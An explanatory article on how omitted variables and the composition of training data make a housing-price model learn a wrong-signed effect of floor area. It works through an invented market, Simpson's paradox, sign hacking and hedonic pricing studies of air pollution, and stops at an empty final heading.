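# Spurious correlations learned from the composition of training data: why a housing model can price small homes higher

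## The housing example and what it illustrates

A machine-learning model predicts new cases from regularities in recorded examples. Some of those regularities hold in the examples but do not reflect what would happen if someone changed one of the quantities involved. Statisticians call these spurious correlations. Which ones a model learns depends partly on which cases its builders collected and what they recorded about each. For example, a model trained on past home sales can predict a higher price for a home when someone lowers the figure for its floor area, although hardly any buyer would pay more for a smaller version of the same home.

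In the blog post *Effective testing for machine learning systems*, Jeremy Jordan (2020) used this case to explain why accuracy figures are not enough. Jordan asks the reader to imagine a developer who takes a random row from a table of home sales, lowers only the square footage and runs the model on the altered row. The model predicts a higher price than the one in the original row. The developer then finds that the table has no column for neighbourhood or location. Its small homes are mostly in expensive cities, so the model has learned that smaller homes tend to cost more.

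Jordan's example is hypothetical, with no dataset, fitted model or figures, so it shows how such a result could arise but not how often it does. Jordan compares the new prediction with the home's recorded price. A model that overpriced the home from the start could fail this test even if its prediction fell when the home shrank. Comparing the model's predictions before and after the change is safer.

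Jordan's check is a directional expectation test, which Jordan took from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The tester changes one input of a trained model, holds the others fixed and checks whether the output moves in the expected direction. The expectation comes from knowledge of the subject, such as that extra floor area does not lower a home's price, other things equal.

### What the model receives and what it learns

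The table in the example has one row per sale. Each row holds the sale price and some facts about the home, such as its floor area and its number of bathrooms. The facts that the model receives are its features. The price, which it has to predict, is its target. James and colleagues (2023), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, a textbook, write the relation between features and target as

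Y = f(X) + ε

Here Y is the price, X stands for all the features, and f is the unknown rule that links the features to the price. ε (epsilon) is the part of the price that the features do not account for. Training means estimating f from the rows of the table, called the training data, by adjusting the numbers inside the model until its predicted prices are close to the recorded ones.

In *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems*, a response published two weeks after Jordan's post, Yan (2020) explains that tests of ordinary software check logic that a programmer wrote, while tests of a trained model check logic that the model learned. No line of the housing model's code lowers the price for extra space, because the model learned that rule and it exists only in the fitted parameters.

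James and colleagues point out that ε may contain unmeasured variables that would have been useful for predicting Y. Location seems to be one of these, since it affects the price and the table leaves it out. But the textbook also takes ε to be independent of X, and in Jordan's dataset location is not independent of floor area, so it can't be treated as harmless noise. A small floor area suggests that the home is probably in an expensive city. A rule that fits the prices well will therefore use floor area both as a measure of space and as a clue to the city, and the model cannot separate the two. If the clue to the city affects the predicted price more than the space does, the learned effect of floor area is negative (the next section gives the formula).

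When the developer lowers the square footage and "holds the others fixed", only the features recorded in the table stay fixed. The number of bathrooms stays the same because the table has a column for it, but there is no column for location. In effect, the model is estimating the price of a smaller home that is also more likely to be in an expensive city, so the predicted price rises.

Developers normally keep some rows out of training and use this held-out data to check the model's accuracy afterwards. A good held-out score is evidence that the model has learned something that carries over to sales it never trained on, but it is poor evidence that the model has learned how floor area affects price. The held-out rows come from the same collection as the training rows, so they also lack the location column, and their small homes also stand mostly in expensive cities. A model that prices small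 homes higher will therefore score better on them too. Ribeiro and colleagues note that held-out datasets often contain the same biases as the training data.

### Correlation and the omitted variable

Floor area and price are negatively correlated in Jordan's dataset, so smaller homes tend to have higher prices. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) uses "correlation" broadly, for any observed relationship in which a change in one variable tends to coincide with a change in another. The relationship can be positive or negative and need not be linear.

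Two variables can be correlated because one affects the other, because a third variable lies behind both, or by chance. In the housing example, the third variable is location. It is an omitted variable, meaning that it affects the outcome and is related to a feature the model sees, but is not given to the model. The colour of the front door is also missing from the table, but its absence does no harm if it has no bearing on price. If small homes were just as common in cheap towns as in expensive cities, leaving location out would make the predictions less accurate but would not lead the model to associate small size with a high price.

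In the textbook case of a spurious correlation, neither variable affects the other. In the housing example, floor area does affect price, but in the opposite direction from the one the model has learned. Economists would call this a wrong-signed effect, meaning that the estimated effect runs in the opposite direction from what someone who knows the subject would expect. The relation between size and price is spurious in the sense that it holds in the training data but does not reflect how changing a home's size would affect its price.

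That definition is narrower than the way many machine-learning researchers use the term. Bell and Wang surveyed the field's papers and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers more often objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to carry over to new data, differed from what a human would use, or did social harm. The housing example shows why the causal definition is still useful. Floor area is relevant to price, and any appraiser would want to know it, so checking which features the model uses would reveal nothing suspicious. The learned relation would also carry over to new data as long as the new sales had the same mix of homes. The model gets the direction of the effect wrong, and one notices this only by asking what would happen if the floor area changed.

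### Two questions for one model

Someone who types a home's features into the model may want to know either of two things:

- What does a home with these recorded features usually sell for?
- What would this home sell for if it were larger?

They sound alike, and the same model will return a number for both. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, treat them as separate tasks. Asking for the usual price is prediction, which maps some features of the world to others. Asking about a larger version of the home is counterfactual prediction, which concerns what the world would be like if something in it had been different. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, use a notation that makes the difference visible. In the housing case, and with the other features left out for brevity, the two quantities are

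E[price | area = a] and E[price | do(area = a)]

E means "the average of". The expression on the left is the average price among homes that have floor area a. The "do" in the other expression marks an intervention, so that expression is the average price if somebody set the floor area to a by building on or knocking down. Changing a home's size this way leaves it in the same city, whereas comparing homes that already differ in size often means comparing homes in different cities.

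Suppose a lender has a list of homes from the same market, with floor areas and bathrooms but no addresses, and wants to estimate their prices. The model's higher estimates for the small homes are correct for this purpose because most of those homes are in expensive cities. Pricing them below the large homes would make the lender's estimates less accurate. The model's estimates are right only on average, and it will tend to price a small home too high in a cheap town and too low in an expensive city. Bell and Wang make the general point that a correlation can be spurious and still useful for prediction.

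Suppose the owner of one of those small homes is thinking of adding a room and uses the same model. When the owner enters the larger floor area, the predicted price falls. Taken as advice, this would mean that the extension lowers the home's value and that removing a room would raise it. The model works well for the lender, but its estimate of the effect of adding a room has the wrong sign.

Failing a directional test does not by itself show that the model is bad at what its developers trained it to do. Training rewarded it for matching recorded prices, which is what a lender needs. The test checks whether it correctly predicts how changing a home would affect its price, which is what an owner needs. A developer who only needs estimates for lenders could reasonably object that the test is unfair, provided future homes have the same mix of sizes and locations as past ones. That objection no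 longer holds once people use the model to decide what to build, or read its output as an account of what buyers value.

James and colleagues use house prices to separate two purposes of modelling. In their terms, asking whether a house is under- or over-valued is prediction. Asking how much extra a house will be worth with a view of the river is inference, by which they mean understanding the association between a feature and the price. But the second question is easily read as asking how much a view would add to a house that lacks one. The association between views and prices may not answer that, because houses on the river may differ from other houses in many other ways.

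This distinction mattered when the American brokerage Compass was deciding whether to invest in two products in 2019. Provost and Ipeirotis (2026), who were among the people making the choice, describe the case in *AI Strategy*. One product predicted which of an agent's contacts were likely to sell their homes soon. Records of past sales suited that task, so Compass built the product, and it later reported nine-figure annual gross commission revenue from listings the product had flagged. The other was a "what-if" tool to estimate how long a home would sit on the market at a given asking price. Compass had rich records of past listings but lacked the data needed to isolate the effect of changing the price, so it shelved the tool.

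### Why more sales would not settle it

Whether more data would improve the housing model depends on what is added. A dataset's composition is the mix of cases in it, such as how many small and large homes are in expensive cities and how many of each are in cheap towns. Ten times as many sales with the same composition and the same missing column would give the model a more precise estimate of the same relation between size and price.

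More rows alone would not solve the problem. Suppose that in one market buyers pay more for compact homes because they prefer them, and location makes no difference. In a second market, buyers pay more for space and much more for being in certain cities, where most of the small homes are. Without a location column, both markets could produce the same table of floor areas and prices. Adding a room would lower a home's price in the first market and raise it in the second, but the developer cannot tell from the table which market it came from. Stith and colleagues state the general rule that, without further assumptions, observational data alone cannot show whether the "as-is" question and the question about an intervention have the same answer.

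Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove a version of this that covers datasets of any size. If two possible states of the world generate the same data at every sample size, but the quantity of interest differs between them, no estimation method can converge on the right value in both. A larger or more sophisticated model has the same limitation because it is trained on the same table. The developer needs to add something that isn't in the table, such as each home's location or an assumption about how buyers behave.

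Domain intuition is one such assumption. Almost everyone who has bought or rented a home would reject the idea that buyers prefer smaller homes, and would guess that location had something to do with the odd result. The training procedure has no access to that knowledge. Hernán and colleagues observe that a human expert may identify a variable that matters even when the data do not contain it, whereas an algorithm that ignores the causal structure gives no warning that anything is missing.

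## How leaving out location reverses the effect of size

An invented market with simple numbers shows how far wrong the housing model can go. In this market every home's price, in thousands, follows one rule:

price = 50 + 2 × area + 400 × city

Here area is the floor area in square metres, and city is 1 for a home in the city and 0 for one in the suburbs. An extra square metre adds 2 thousand to the price of any home, and a city address adds 400 thousand. Half the homes are in the city. City homes average 60 m² and suburban homes 140 m², with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 m² in each place. Prices have no noise, so two homes of the same size in the same place cost the same.

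A developer now trains a model on area and price, without the city column. The simplest choice is a straight line fitted by least squares, which means choosing the line that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For this market the line is

predicted price = 688 − 2.38 × area

| Home | Actual price (thousands) | Predicted price (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| City, 45 m² | 540 | 581 |
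| City, 60 m² | 570 | 545 |
| City, 75 m² | 600 | 510 |
| Suburb, 125 m² | 300 | 390 |
| Suburb, 140 m² | 330 | 355 |
| Suburb, 155 m² | 360 | 319 |

Actual prices rise with size within both the city and the suburbs, but the model's predictions fall with size across the whole table. Suppose the owner of the 140 m² suburban home adds 20 m². This raises the home's value from 330 to 370 thousand, but lowers the model's prediction from about 355 to about 307 thousand.

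### Deriving the slope

With a single feature, the least-squares slope is the covariance of the feature and the target divided by the feature's variance. The covariance of area and price is the average, over all homes, of each home's difference from the average area multiplied by its difference from the average price. The variance of area is its covariance with itself.

Replacing price with the rule that generates it gives

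cov(area, price) = cov(area, 50 + 2 × area + 400 × city)

The 50 is the same for every home, so it drops out. The other two terms separate:

cov(area, price) = 2 × var(area) + 400 × cov(area, city)

Dividing both sides by the variance of area leaves the fitted slope on the left:

fitted slope = 2 + 400 × cov(area, city) ÷ var(area)

The fitted slope equals the true slope plus a second term, which is the effect of the omitted variable multiplied by its covariance with size and divided by the variance of size. Econometricians call this second term omitted-variable bias. *Como medir o invisível?* (2026), a Portuguese-language paper on proxies for unobservable variables, derives the same expression for data with noise. The noise adds one more term, which averages to zero if the noise is unrelated to both the feature and the omitted variable.

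The market's two missing numbers are easy to find. Average area over all homes is 100 m², and the average of the city column is 0.5. A typical city home is 40 m² below the first average and 0.5 above the second, and the product is −20. A typical suburban home is 40 m² above and 0.5 below, which also gives −20. The covariance is therefore −20, since departures from the local average size cancel out within each place. The variance of area has a part from the distance between each local average and the overall one, 40² = 1,600, and a part from the spread within each place, 15² = 225. Together they make 1,825, so

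fitted slope = 2 + 400 × (−20 ÷ 1,825) = 2 − 4.38 = −2.38

The ratio −20 ÷ 1,825, or about −0.011, is the slope from using area to predict whether a home is in the city. Each extra square metre lowers the estimated chance of a city address by about 1.1 percentage points. Because a city address adds 400 thousand to the price, this lowers the model's estimate by 4.38 thousand, while the extra space itself adds only 2 thousand.

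The formula extends to models with several features. The ratio then becomes the feature's coefficient in a regression that predicts the omitted variable from the remaining features. Moeltner's *OV Bias in OLS Regression* applies this to real property sales, with the logarithm of price as the target. Moeltner fitted a model with eleven features, then dropped the distance to the airport, whose coefficient was 0.108. Population density had a coefficient of −0.003 in the full model, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.386 in the regression predicting airport distance. The formula gives a shift of 0.108 × 0.386, or about 0.042. In the smaller model, the coefficient for density rose to 0.039 and became statistically significant. Floor area had almost no link to airport distance once the other features were accounted for, so its coefficient stayed at 0.595.

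The match is expected because the formula is an algebraic identity for least-squares fits. It does not confirm that the full model was right, which Moeltner assumes for the exercise. The example does show that omitting a variable can badly distort one coefficient and leave another in the same model unchanged. Finding the distorted coefficients requires checking which features are related to the missing variable.

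### When the sign reverses

Leaving out a relevant variable reverses an effect only in some cases. Let b be the true slope for the included variable, c the effect of the omitted variable, and d the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the included one. The fitted slope is then b + c × d. It has the wrong sign exactly when c × d has the opposite sign to b and a larger absolute value. In the running example, b is 2 and c × d is −4.38, so the fitted slope is −2.38.

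The city premium reverses the slope only when it exceeds 182.5 thousand. The bias equals the premium times 0.011, so at that figure it cancels the true slope. Below it, the fitted line slopes upwards, but too gently. With a premium of 100 thousand, the slope would be about 0.9, less than half the true value. That model would pass a directional test and still badly underestimate what an extension is worth. When the bias is large enough to reverse the sign, people can notice it without knowing the true slope. Sensitivity analysis also starts from the question of how strong an unseen variable would have to be to change a conclusion.

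The condition can be written with correlation coefficients, which are covariances rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, give it for two features scored so that all the correlations are positive. Including both features reverses the effect of the one less correlated with the outcome if the correlation between the features exceeds the ratio of the weaker correlation with the outcome to the stronger. In the housing market, the correlations are all positive if we replace size with smallness, defined as the negative of area. Smallness correlates with price at 0.82, a city address correlates with price at 0.97, and the two features correlate with each other at 0.94. The ratio 0.82 ÷ 0.97 is 0.85, which is less than 0.94, so the effect of smallness changes sign when location is included.

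This gives a rough way to rule out omitted variables as the cause of the reversal. No correlation can exceed 1, so, at least in this two-feature case, an omitted variable can by itself reverse the sign of size's effect only if it correlates with price more strongly than size does.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group weakens, disappears or reverses in the pooled data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces it to papers by Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Yule in 1903, although the name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. In the running example, price rises by 2 thousand per square metre in both the city and the suburbs, but falls by 2.38 thousand per square metre in the pooled data.

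A medical case that Nickerson and Brown retell has the same structure. Doctors compared open surgery for kidney stones with a less invasive operation through a small puncture. Open surgery succeeded more often on large stones (73% against 69%) and more often on small ones (93% against 87%). Over all patients, though, it succeeded less often, 78% against 83%. Of the 350 open operations, 263 were for large stones, which are harder to treat. Only 80 of the 350 puncture operations were. Each overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for large and small stones, and the weights differ:

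- Open surgery: (263 × 73% + 87 × 93%) ÷ 350 = 78%
- Puncture: (80 × 69% + 270 × 87%) ÷ 350 = 83%

Stone size plays the same role here as location does in the housing market. If doctors had used both operations on the same mix of stones, the weights would have been the same for both operations and the trend could not have reversed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, pooling can't reverse a trend when the grouping is unrelated to the feature.

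*A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) studies how averaging data by geographic zone affects statistical relations. It shows that the slope across all cases is a weighted average of the slope between zones and the slope within them. The weight on the between-zone slope is the share of the feature's variance that lies between zones.

In the housing market, the average city home is 80 m² smaller than the average suburban home and costs 240 thousand more (570 against 330). The between-zone slope is therefore −3, and the within-zone slope is 2. The parts of the variance are the 1,600 and the 225 found earlier:

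(1,600 × (−3) + 225 × 2) ÷ 1,825 = −2.38

The result is the same as before, but the cause is easier to see. About 88% of the variation in size is between city and suburb, so the fitted line mostly compares city homes with suburban homes. It gives little information about how price varies with size among homes in the same place. Huang also points out that comparing the averages of two zones always gives a perfect correlation, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The −3 comes from one comparison of two averages, however many homes each average includes.

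*Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects* (2015) proves that the least-squares coefficient changes sign wherever Simpson's paradox occurs, but that it can also change sign without the paradox. The paper mentions a well-known study of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which connected its result with Simpson's name even though the apparent bias did not reverse in every department. For a developer with sales from fifty cities, the coefficient for size could therefore turn positive once location is in the model, even if a handful of those cities show the opposite trend.

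It is harder to say how often such reversals happen. The Stanford entry cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed one. That rate is a poor guide to housing data, because homes are not assigned to places at random. High land prices are an obvious reason to build small homes in the places where homes cost most.

### The geometry, and a warning about added variables

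Hu and Yang (2026), in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, explain sign reversals geometrically. They treat each column of the table as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every row. If each column's average is first subtracted from its values, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between their columns. Fitting a regression then means scaling the feature arrows and adding them together to get as close as possible to the tip of the price arrow. A negative coefficient reverses the direction of its feature's arrow.

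The running example has no noise, so its three arrows lie in one plane. It is again easier to work with smallness than size. The city arrow is 14° from the price arrow and the smallness arrow is 35° from it on the same side, so the city arrow lies between the other two. When smallness is the only feature, moving forwards along its arrow gets closer to the price, so the model gives smaller homes higher prices. When city is added, moving forwards along the city arrow gets most of the way to the price, but ends slightly to the smallness side. Moving backwards along the smallness arrow corrects this, so smallness gets a negative coefficient, which is equivalent to a positive coefficient for size.

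Hu and Yang generalise this with a rule for the flat case. When a feature's arrow makes an acute angle with the outcome's, adding a variable reverses the sign of the feature's coefficient if the new variable's arrow, or one pointing in exactly the opposite direction, lies inside that angle. They also show that removing such a variable reverses the sign back.

The picture doesn't involve causes, so any column whose arrow falls inside the angle will flip the sign, whether it records location or random numbers. Hu and Yang prove that, for any given dataset, such columns fill a region of the space with positive volume, so they aren't isolated exceptions. Under their assumptions, someone who searches through enough independent candidates will almost certainly find one. They call deliberately flipping a sign this way "sign hacking".

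One test used measurements of gene activity in the eyes of 120 rats. The starting model gave one gene probe a coefficient of −0.018 alongside 16 control variables. A search through 19,007 other probes found one that, when added to the model, changed the coefficient to 0.214, significant at the 10% level. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, also favoured the model with the added probe. The original coefficient had a standard error of 0.119, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the search produced a weak effect rather than overturning a firm result. The result is still worrying because the new model passed the usual checks.

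The case for including location in the housing model rests on outside knowledge that buyers pay for it and that builders put smaller homes where land is expensive. A column is not the right one merely because adding it makes the effect of size positive, and a developer who tried hundreds of columns until that happened would have much weaker grounds for trusting the result.

Adding a column to a model can give a misleading estimate even when nobody was trying to change its sign. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) shows that adding an instrument, meaning a variable that affects the feature but has no other connection to the outcome, can reverse a sign just as leaving out a cause can. Suppose, in the running example, that the city premium is only 170 thousand and that builders drew lots to decide how far each home would depart from the average size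 in its area. With size as the only feature, the fitted slope is 2 − 170 × 20 ÷ 1,825, or about 0.14, which is too low but has the right sign.

Now the developer adds a column recording each home's draw. This accounts for the variation in size that is unrelated to location, so homes with the same draw differ in size only because of location. The city homes are 80 m² smaller, which lowers their price by 160 thousand, but their location raises it by 170 thousand, so they are 10 thousand more expensive. The slope becomes −10 ÷ 80, or −0.125. The model now matches every price exactly, because size and draw together determine location, but its slope has the wrong sign even though the less accurate model got the sign right.

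### More homes settle the estimate on the wrong value

Neither the premium of 400 nor the ratio of −20 to 1,825 depends on how many homes are in the table. They are properties of the market and of the mix of homes in it, and a different share of city homes would change the ratio. More homes from the same mix only reduce the random variation around −2.38. If sizes in each place follow a bell curve and the developer draws homes at random, repeated samples would give these results:

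| Homes in the training data | Range containing 95% of fitted slopes |
|---|---|
| 100 | −2.67 to −2.10 |
| 10,000 | −2.41 to −2.36 |
| 1,000,000 | −2.386 to −2.381 |

The true slope of 2 is far outside all of these ranges, and the narrower ranges are more misleading to anyone who takes a small margin of error as a sign of a reliable estimate. Jerry Brunner writes in his lecture slides *Omitted Variables* (University of Toronto, 2018) that such an estimate "converges to the wrong thing". A small sample might give the right answer by luck, but this becomes less likely as the sample grows.

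Brunner counts unknowns to explain why two different markets can produce the same table of data. If a feature and an outcome jointly follow a normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, data on them can determine only two averages, two variances and a covariance. The model that generates the data has six unknowns, including the covariance between the feature and everything left out, so those five quantities are compatible with any true slope.

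In the running example, prices fall on two separate upward-sloping lines. A developer who plotted them against size would see at once that some other factor divides the homes into two groups, and a flexible enough model could fit the pattern. With noisy prices and dozens of towns, the lines would be hard to tell apart.

With the location column, three homes are enough to find both the effect of size and the city premium. City homes of 50 and 70 m² cost 550 and 590 thousand, so each extra square metre adds 2 thousand. At that rate, space accounts for 280 thousand of the price of a 140 m² suburban home that costs 330 thousand, which leaves a base price of 50 thousand. The base price in the city is 450 thousand, so the city premium is 400 thousand. If prices were noisy, more homes would be needed, but the estimates would still settle on the right values.

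Larger samples do protect against the other kind of reversal, which comes from searching. In simulations, Hu and Yang tried to turn one of two truly positive coefficients negative, while keeping the other positive, by adding columns of random numbers. With 20 cases and weak effects, a search through 100 million columns succeeded in almost every sample that had started with the right signs. With 100 cases and stronger effects, it succeeded only when the two original features were very highly correlated, and then in only 11% of samples. A random column correlates with size and price by chance, and such chance correlations become rarer as the number of cases grows. Location is related to both in the market itself, so the relation remains as more sales are added.

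## Wrong-signed effects in real housing data

In the invented market, leaving out location made extra space appear to lower a home's price. Economists have faced the same problem in real sales for decades, because they use sale prices to estimate what buyers pay for each attribute of a home. They usually do this with hedonic regression, which relates the prices of differing products to their attributes. Bajari, Cooley and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory-Based Approach to Hedonic Price Regressions with Time-Varying Unobserved Product Attributes*, explain that economists read each coefficient as an implicit price, or how much the market price changes when one attribute increases and the others stay fixed.

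The method can put a value on things that nobody sells separately, such as clean air or access to a good school. Bishop, Kuminoff and colleagues write in *Best Practices for Using Hedonic Property Value Models* that it has been applied thousands of times since the 1970s. In a typical set of results, from the National Association of Realtors' *Value of Housing Characteristics* (2003), which used sales from the Philadelphia area, each extra bedroom added about 4% to the price and each full bathroom about 24%. Both signs are what a buyer would expect, but 24% is a lot for one room, perhaps because homes with several bathrooms are also better in ways that the data did not record.

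Bajari and colleagues call such unrecorded attributes the main problem with hedonic regression. A dataset may include a house's floor area, lot size and the average education level in the neighbourhood, but leave out the crime rate, the landscaping or how attractive the house looks from the street. Buyers notice these things and adjust what they pay. Desirable attributes tend to occur together, so a regression that omits some of them will usually overestimate the value of the rest. An undesirable attribute can even appear to raise prices if it is most common in places that buyers like for other reasons.

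### Dirtier air and higher prices

Air pollution is one such attribute. In *Pricing Neighborhood Amenities*, Bell, Calder-Wang and Zhong (2023) compared home values across US counties in 2019. They measured prices with the property company Zillow's index of typical single-family home values, with a separate figure for each number of bedrooms, which gave them 8,322 observations. They measured pollution with each county's median daily Air Quality Index for the year, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) score that combines five pollutants and is higher when the air is dirtier.

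Among homes with the same number of bedrooms, prices were higher where the air was dirtier. The estimated elasticity of price with respect to pollution was 0.146, meaning that prices were about 1.5% higher where pollution was 10% higher. Interpreted as an implicit price, this would mean that buyers pay extra for pollution.

Bell and colleagues explain the result with two imaginary residents of California. Alice has an expensive townhouse in downtown Los Angeles, where the air is poor. Bob has a cheap one in the small town of Susanville, where the air is pristine. A regression on these two homes would attribute the whole difference in price to the air, although Los Angeles has many other things buyers want. It would be fairer to compare Alice's home with one of similar quality in Orange County, where the air is cleaner and the home costs more.

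Economists often try to deal with unrecorded quality by adding a control, a column that stands in for it. Bell and colleagues added median household income, since richer households tend to buy better homes in better places. The elasticity fell to 0.038 but was still positive, which is the wrong sign, even though the share of price variation explained by the regression rose from 41% to 69%.

Only 1,063 of the 3,033 counties had air readings. Bell and colleagues filled in the rest with an average of the other counties' readings, giving nearby counties much more weight. They report that their results so far are qualitatively similar when they drop the filled-in counties, so the wrong sign does not seem to come from the interpolation.

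### Using a proxy instead of a control

A control such as income fails because it measures quality imperfectly. Some rich households live in ordinary places and some poorer ones live in desirable places, so homes with the same recorded income still differ in quality. The estimated effect of pollution then includes part of that difference.

An imperfect control can leave most of the error in place. Suppose the developer in the running example has no location column but knows each buyer's household income. Income averages 100 thousand in the city and 60 thousand in the suburbs, with a standard deviation of 20 thousand in each place, and within each place it is unrelated to the size of the home. Adding income to the model changes the slope for floor area from −2.38 to −1.90. The true slope is 2, so the control corrects only about a tenth of the error.

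Bell and colleagues use the same kind of imperfect measure in another way. Instead of predicting price from pollution and income, they predict income from price and pollution. In this role they call income a proxy for quality. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the proxy from the price and the attribute of interest.
2. Find how much the price has to change, when the attribute rises by one unit, to leave the predicted proxy where it was.
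3. Take that change in price as the attribute's implicit price.

If the coefficients from step 1 are δp for price and δz for the attribute, the implicit price is −δz ÷ δp. The reasoning is that two homes with the same predicted proxy have the same quality, so any difference in their prices must come from the attribute.

With the invented incomes, step 1 gives

predicted income = 55 + 0.1 × price − 0.2 × area

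An extra square metre lowers the predicted income by 0.2, and a price rise of 2 thousand raises it by the same amount. The method therefore recovers the true value of 2 from the same noisy incomes that were nearly useless as a control.

This works only if price depends on nothing except the recorded attributes and a single scale of quality, and if the proxy is unrelated to the attribute among homes of equal quality. The invented market meets both conditions by design.

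For the county data, Bell and colleagues also built a proxy of their own from migration records in tax returns. It adapts PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search rankings, so that a county ranks highly if it attracts people, and more highly still if it attracts them from other high-ranking counties. They tried income and this ranking both as controls and as proxies:

| Measure of quality | How it enters | Elasticity of price to pollution | Standard error |
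|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.146 | 0.011 |
| Household income | Control | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Household income | Proxy | −0.079 | 0.012 |
| Migration ranking | Control | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Migration ranking | Proxy | −0.406 | 0.055 |

The estimated effect keeps the wrong sign when either measure is used as a control, but has the expected sign when either is used as a proxy. The preferred estimate, from the migration ranking, implies that buyers pay about 4% more for air that is 10% cleaner. Bell and colleagues also sorted the counties by price and pollution into a grid of 121 cells and looked at the ranking in each cell. This method doesn't assume linear relationships, and it showed a trade-off in the same direction.

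### How far to trust the corrected estimate

Bell and colleagues compare their −0.40 with the elasticities of −0.20 to −0.35 estimated by Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone (2005). Chay and Greenstone used a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one factor in a nearly random way. The EPA classifies counties by whether their air meets federal standards, and those that fail face stricter regulation. If a county's classification is close to random, later differences in prices can be attributed to the change in air quality. Bajari and colleagues point out that this strategy also has to treat the whole United States as one housing market.

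The confidence interval around −0.40 overlaps Chay and Greenstone's range, which is encouraging, but the two studies measure different things. Chay and Greenstone looked at airborne particles, while the Air Quality Index combines five pollutants. Chay and Greenstone also sought to estimate the effect of a change in the air alone, whereas Bell and colleagues estimate what a buyer has to pay for cleaner air in the existing market, including any other amenities that usually come with it. They give the example of a town where good schools and good libraries always occur together, so nobody can buy one without paying for the other. A council deciding whether to improve only its library would need an estimate of the library's effect alone.

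The gap between the two proxies' estimates is more worrying. The estimate is −0.079 using income and −0.406 using the migration ranking, about five times as large. If both proxies met the method's assumptions, the estimates should be similar, so at least one proxy probably does not meet them. Only the estimate using the migration ranking is close to Chay and Greenstone's range.

The ranking's estimate may be too large. Bell and colleagues found that merging New York City's five counties into one would put the city in 5th place, whereas Manhattan alone ranks 21st. The ranking therefore partly reflects how many people live in a county. If populous counties also have dirtier air than other counties of the same quality, the ranking is related to pollution in a way that the method does not allow, which would exaggerate the discount for dirty air.

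Ordinary noise in prices would have a similar effect. The method requires two homes with the same attributes and quality to sell for the same price, but a keen buyer may pay more than a cautious one. Suppose haggling adds random variation with a standard deviation of 50 thousand to prices in the running example. The proxy method then gives a slope of about 4.2, which has the right sign but overstates the value of extra space, since the true slope is 2. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes there is no such noise, and cite an objection that real data are unlikely to meet this condition.

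Bajari and colleagues found the expected sign with a different method, using homes in California's Bay Area that sold twice between 1990 and 2006. Suppose a home sold in 1998 for much more than expected from its recorded attributes. Its buyers presumably saw something good that wasn't recorded, so the 1998 price can help account for that hidden quality when the home sells again in 2003. The method allows the value of the hidden quality to change between sales, but assumes that buyers make no systematic mistakes in predicting that change.

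The estimated elasticities of house prices with respect to pollution were −0.07 for PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across), −0.16 for sulphur dioxide and −0.60 for ozone. Simpler regressions on the same sales did not give significant effects with the expected sign for all three pollutants. Even comparing each home only with itself over time did not remove the bias, because a neighbourhood can change in other ways while its air gets cleaner.

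These studies rest on different assumptions and their estimates differ in size, but all of them find that buyers pay more for cleaner air. Together with the fact that people dislike pollution, this is strong evidence that omitted variables cause the positive elasticity in the raw county data.

### How other attributes come out

*The Composition of Hedonic Pricing Models* (Sirmans, Macpherson and Zietz, 2005) reviewed studies that estimate implicit prices for the features of a home. Gated communities, sprinkler systems and double ovens went with higher prices, while nearby hog farms, landfills and high-voltage lines went with lower ones. These signs are unsurprising, but the estimates could still be unsound. A double oven probably indicates an expensive kitchen, and perhaps an expensive house, so its coefficient may be a poor measure of what an owner would gain by installing one.

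Zietz, Zietz and Sirmans (2007), in *Determinants of House Prices*, note that studies of the same attribute differ in the size and significance of its effect, and sometimes in its direction. They suggest that part of the disagreement reflects real differences between buyers. In their own data, buyers of expensive homes valued floor area and bathrooms differently from buyers of cheaper ones, so two accurate studies of different markets could reach different results. A surprising sign, such as a negative effect for bedrooms, is therefore a reason to look for an omitted variable, but it can also be correct.

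Researchers have sometimes identified the missing variable. Sirmans and colleagues found that prices were lower in areas with a higher percentage of Black or Hispanic residents. *A meta study of hedonic pricing models on housing*, a bachelor's thesis (Hummel, 2017), describes a 1981 study in which Jud and Watts examined a related result using sales from Charlotte, North Carolina. Earlier studies had looked at either the racial composition of local schools or their quality. When Jud and Watts included both, the negative effect of racial composition became significantly smaller. Part of the apparent response to pupils' race was associated with school quality.

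An omitted variable can also hide an effect without reversing it. *The Apartment Shortage* (2020), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports clearly positive effects for bedrooms and bathrooms, but no significant effect for being near a train station or a shopping centre. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that such places have other features that are hard to control for. Those features may include noise and traffic, and buyers' dislike of them could cancel out the appeal of being close to trains or shops.

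More recent work often models location explicitly. Khoshnoud, Sirmans and Zietz (2023), in *The Evolution of Hedonic Pricing Models*, reviewed 252 studies from 2005 to 2021 and found many that used spatial models, which account for where homes are in relation to one another.

Floor area usually has the positive sign buyers would expect. JLC's *Factors that support home value*, a building trade article, describes a study by Sirmans and Macpherson that combined results from dozens of smaller, regional studies. On average, an extra 1,000 square feet (93 m²) raised the sale price by more than a third. This is consistent with Jordan's example, because a regional study compares homes within one region and so leaves out most of the difference between expensive cities and cheap towns.

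### Are homes smaller where prices are higher?

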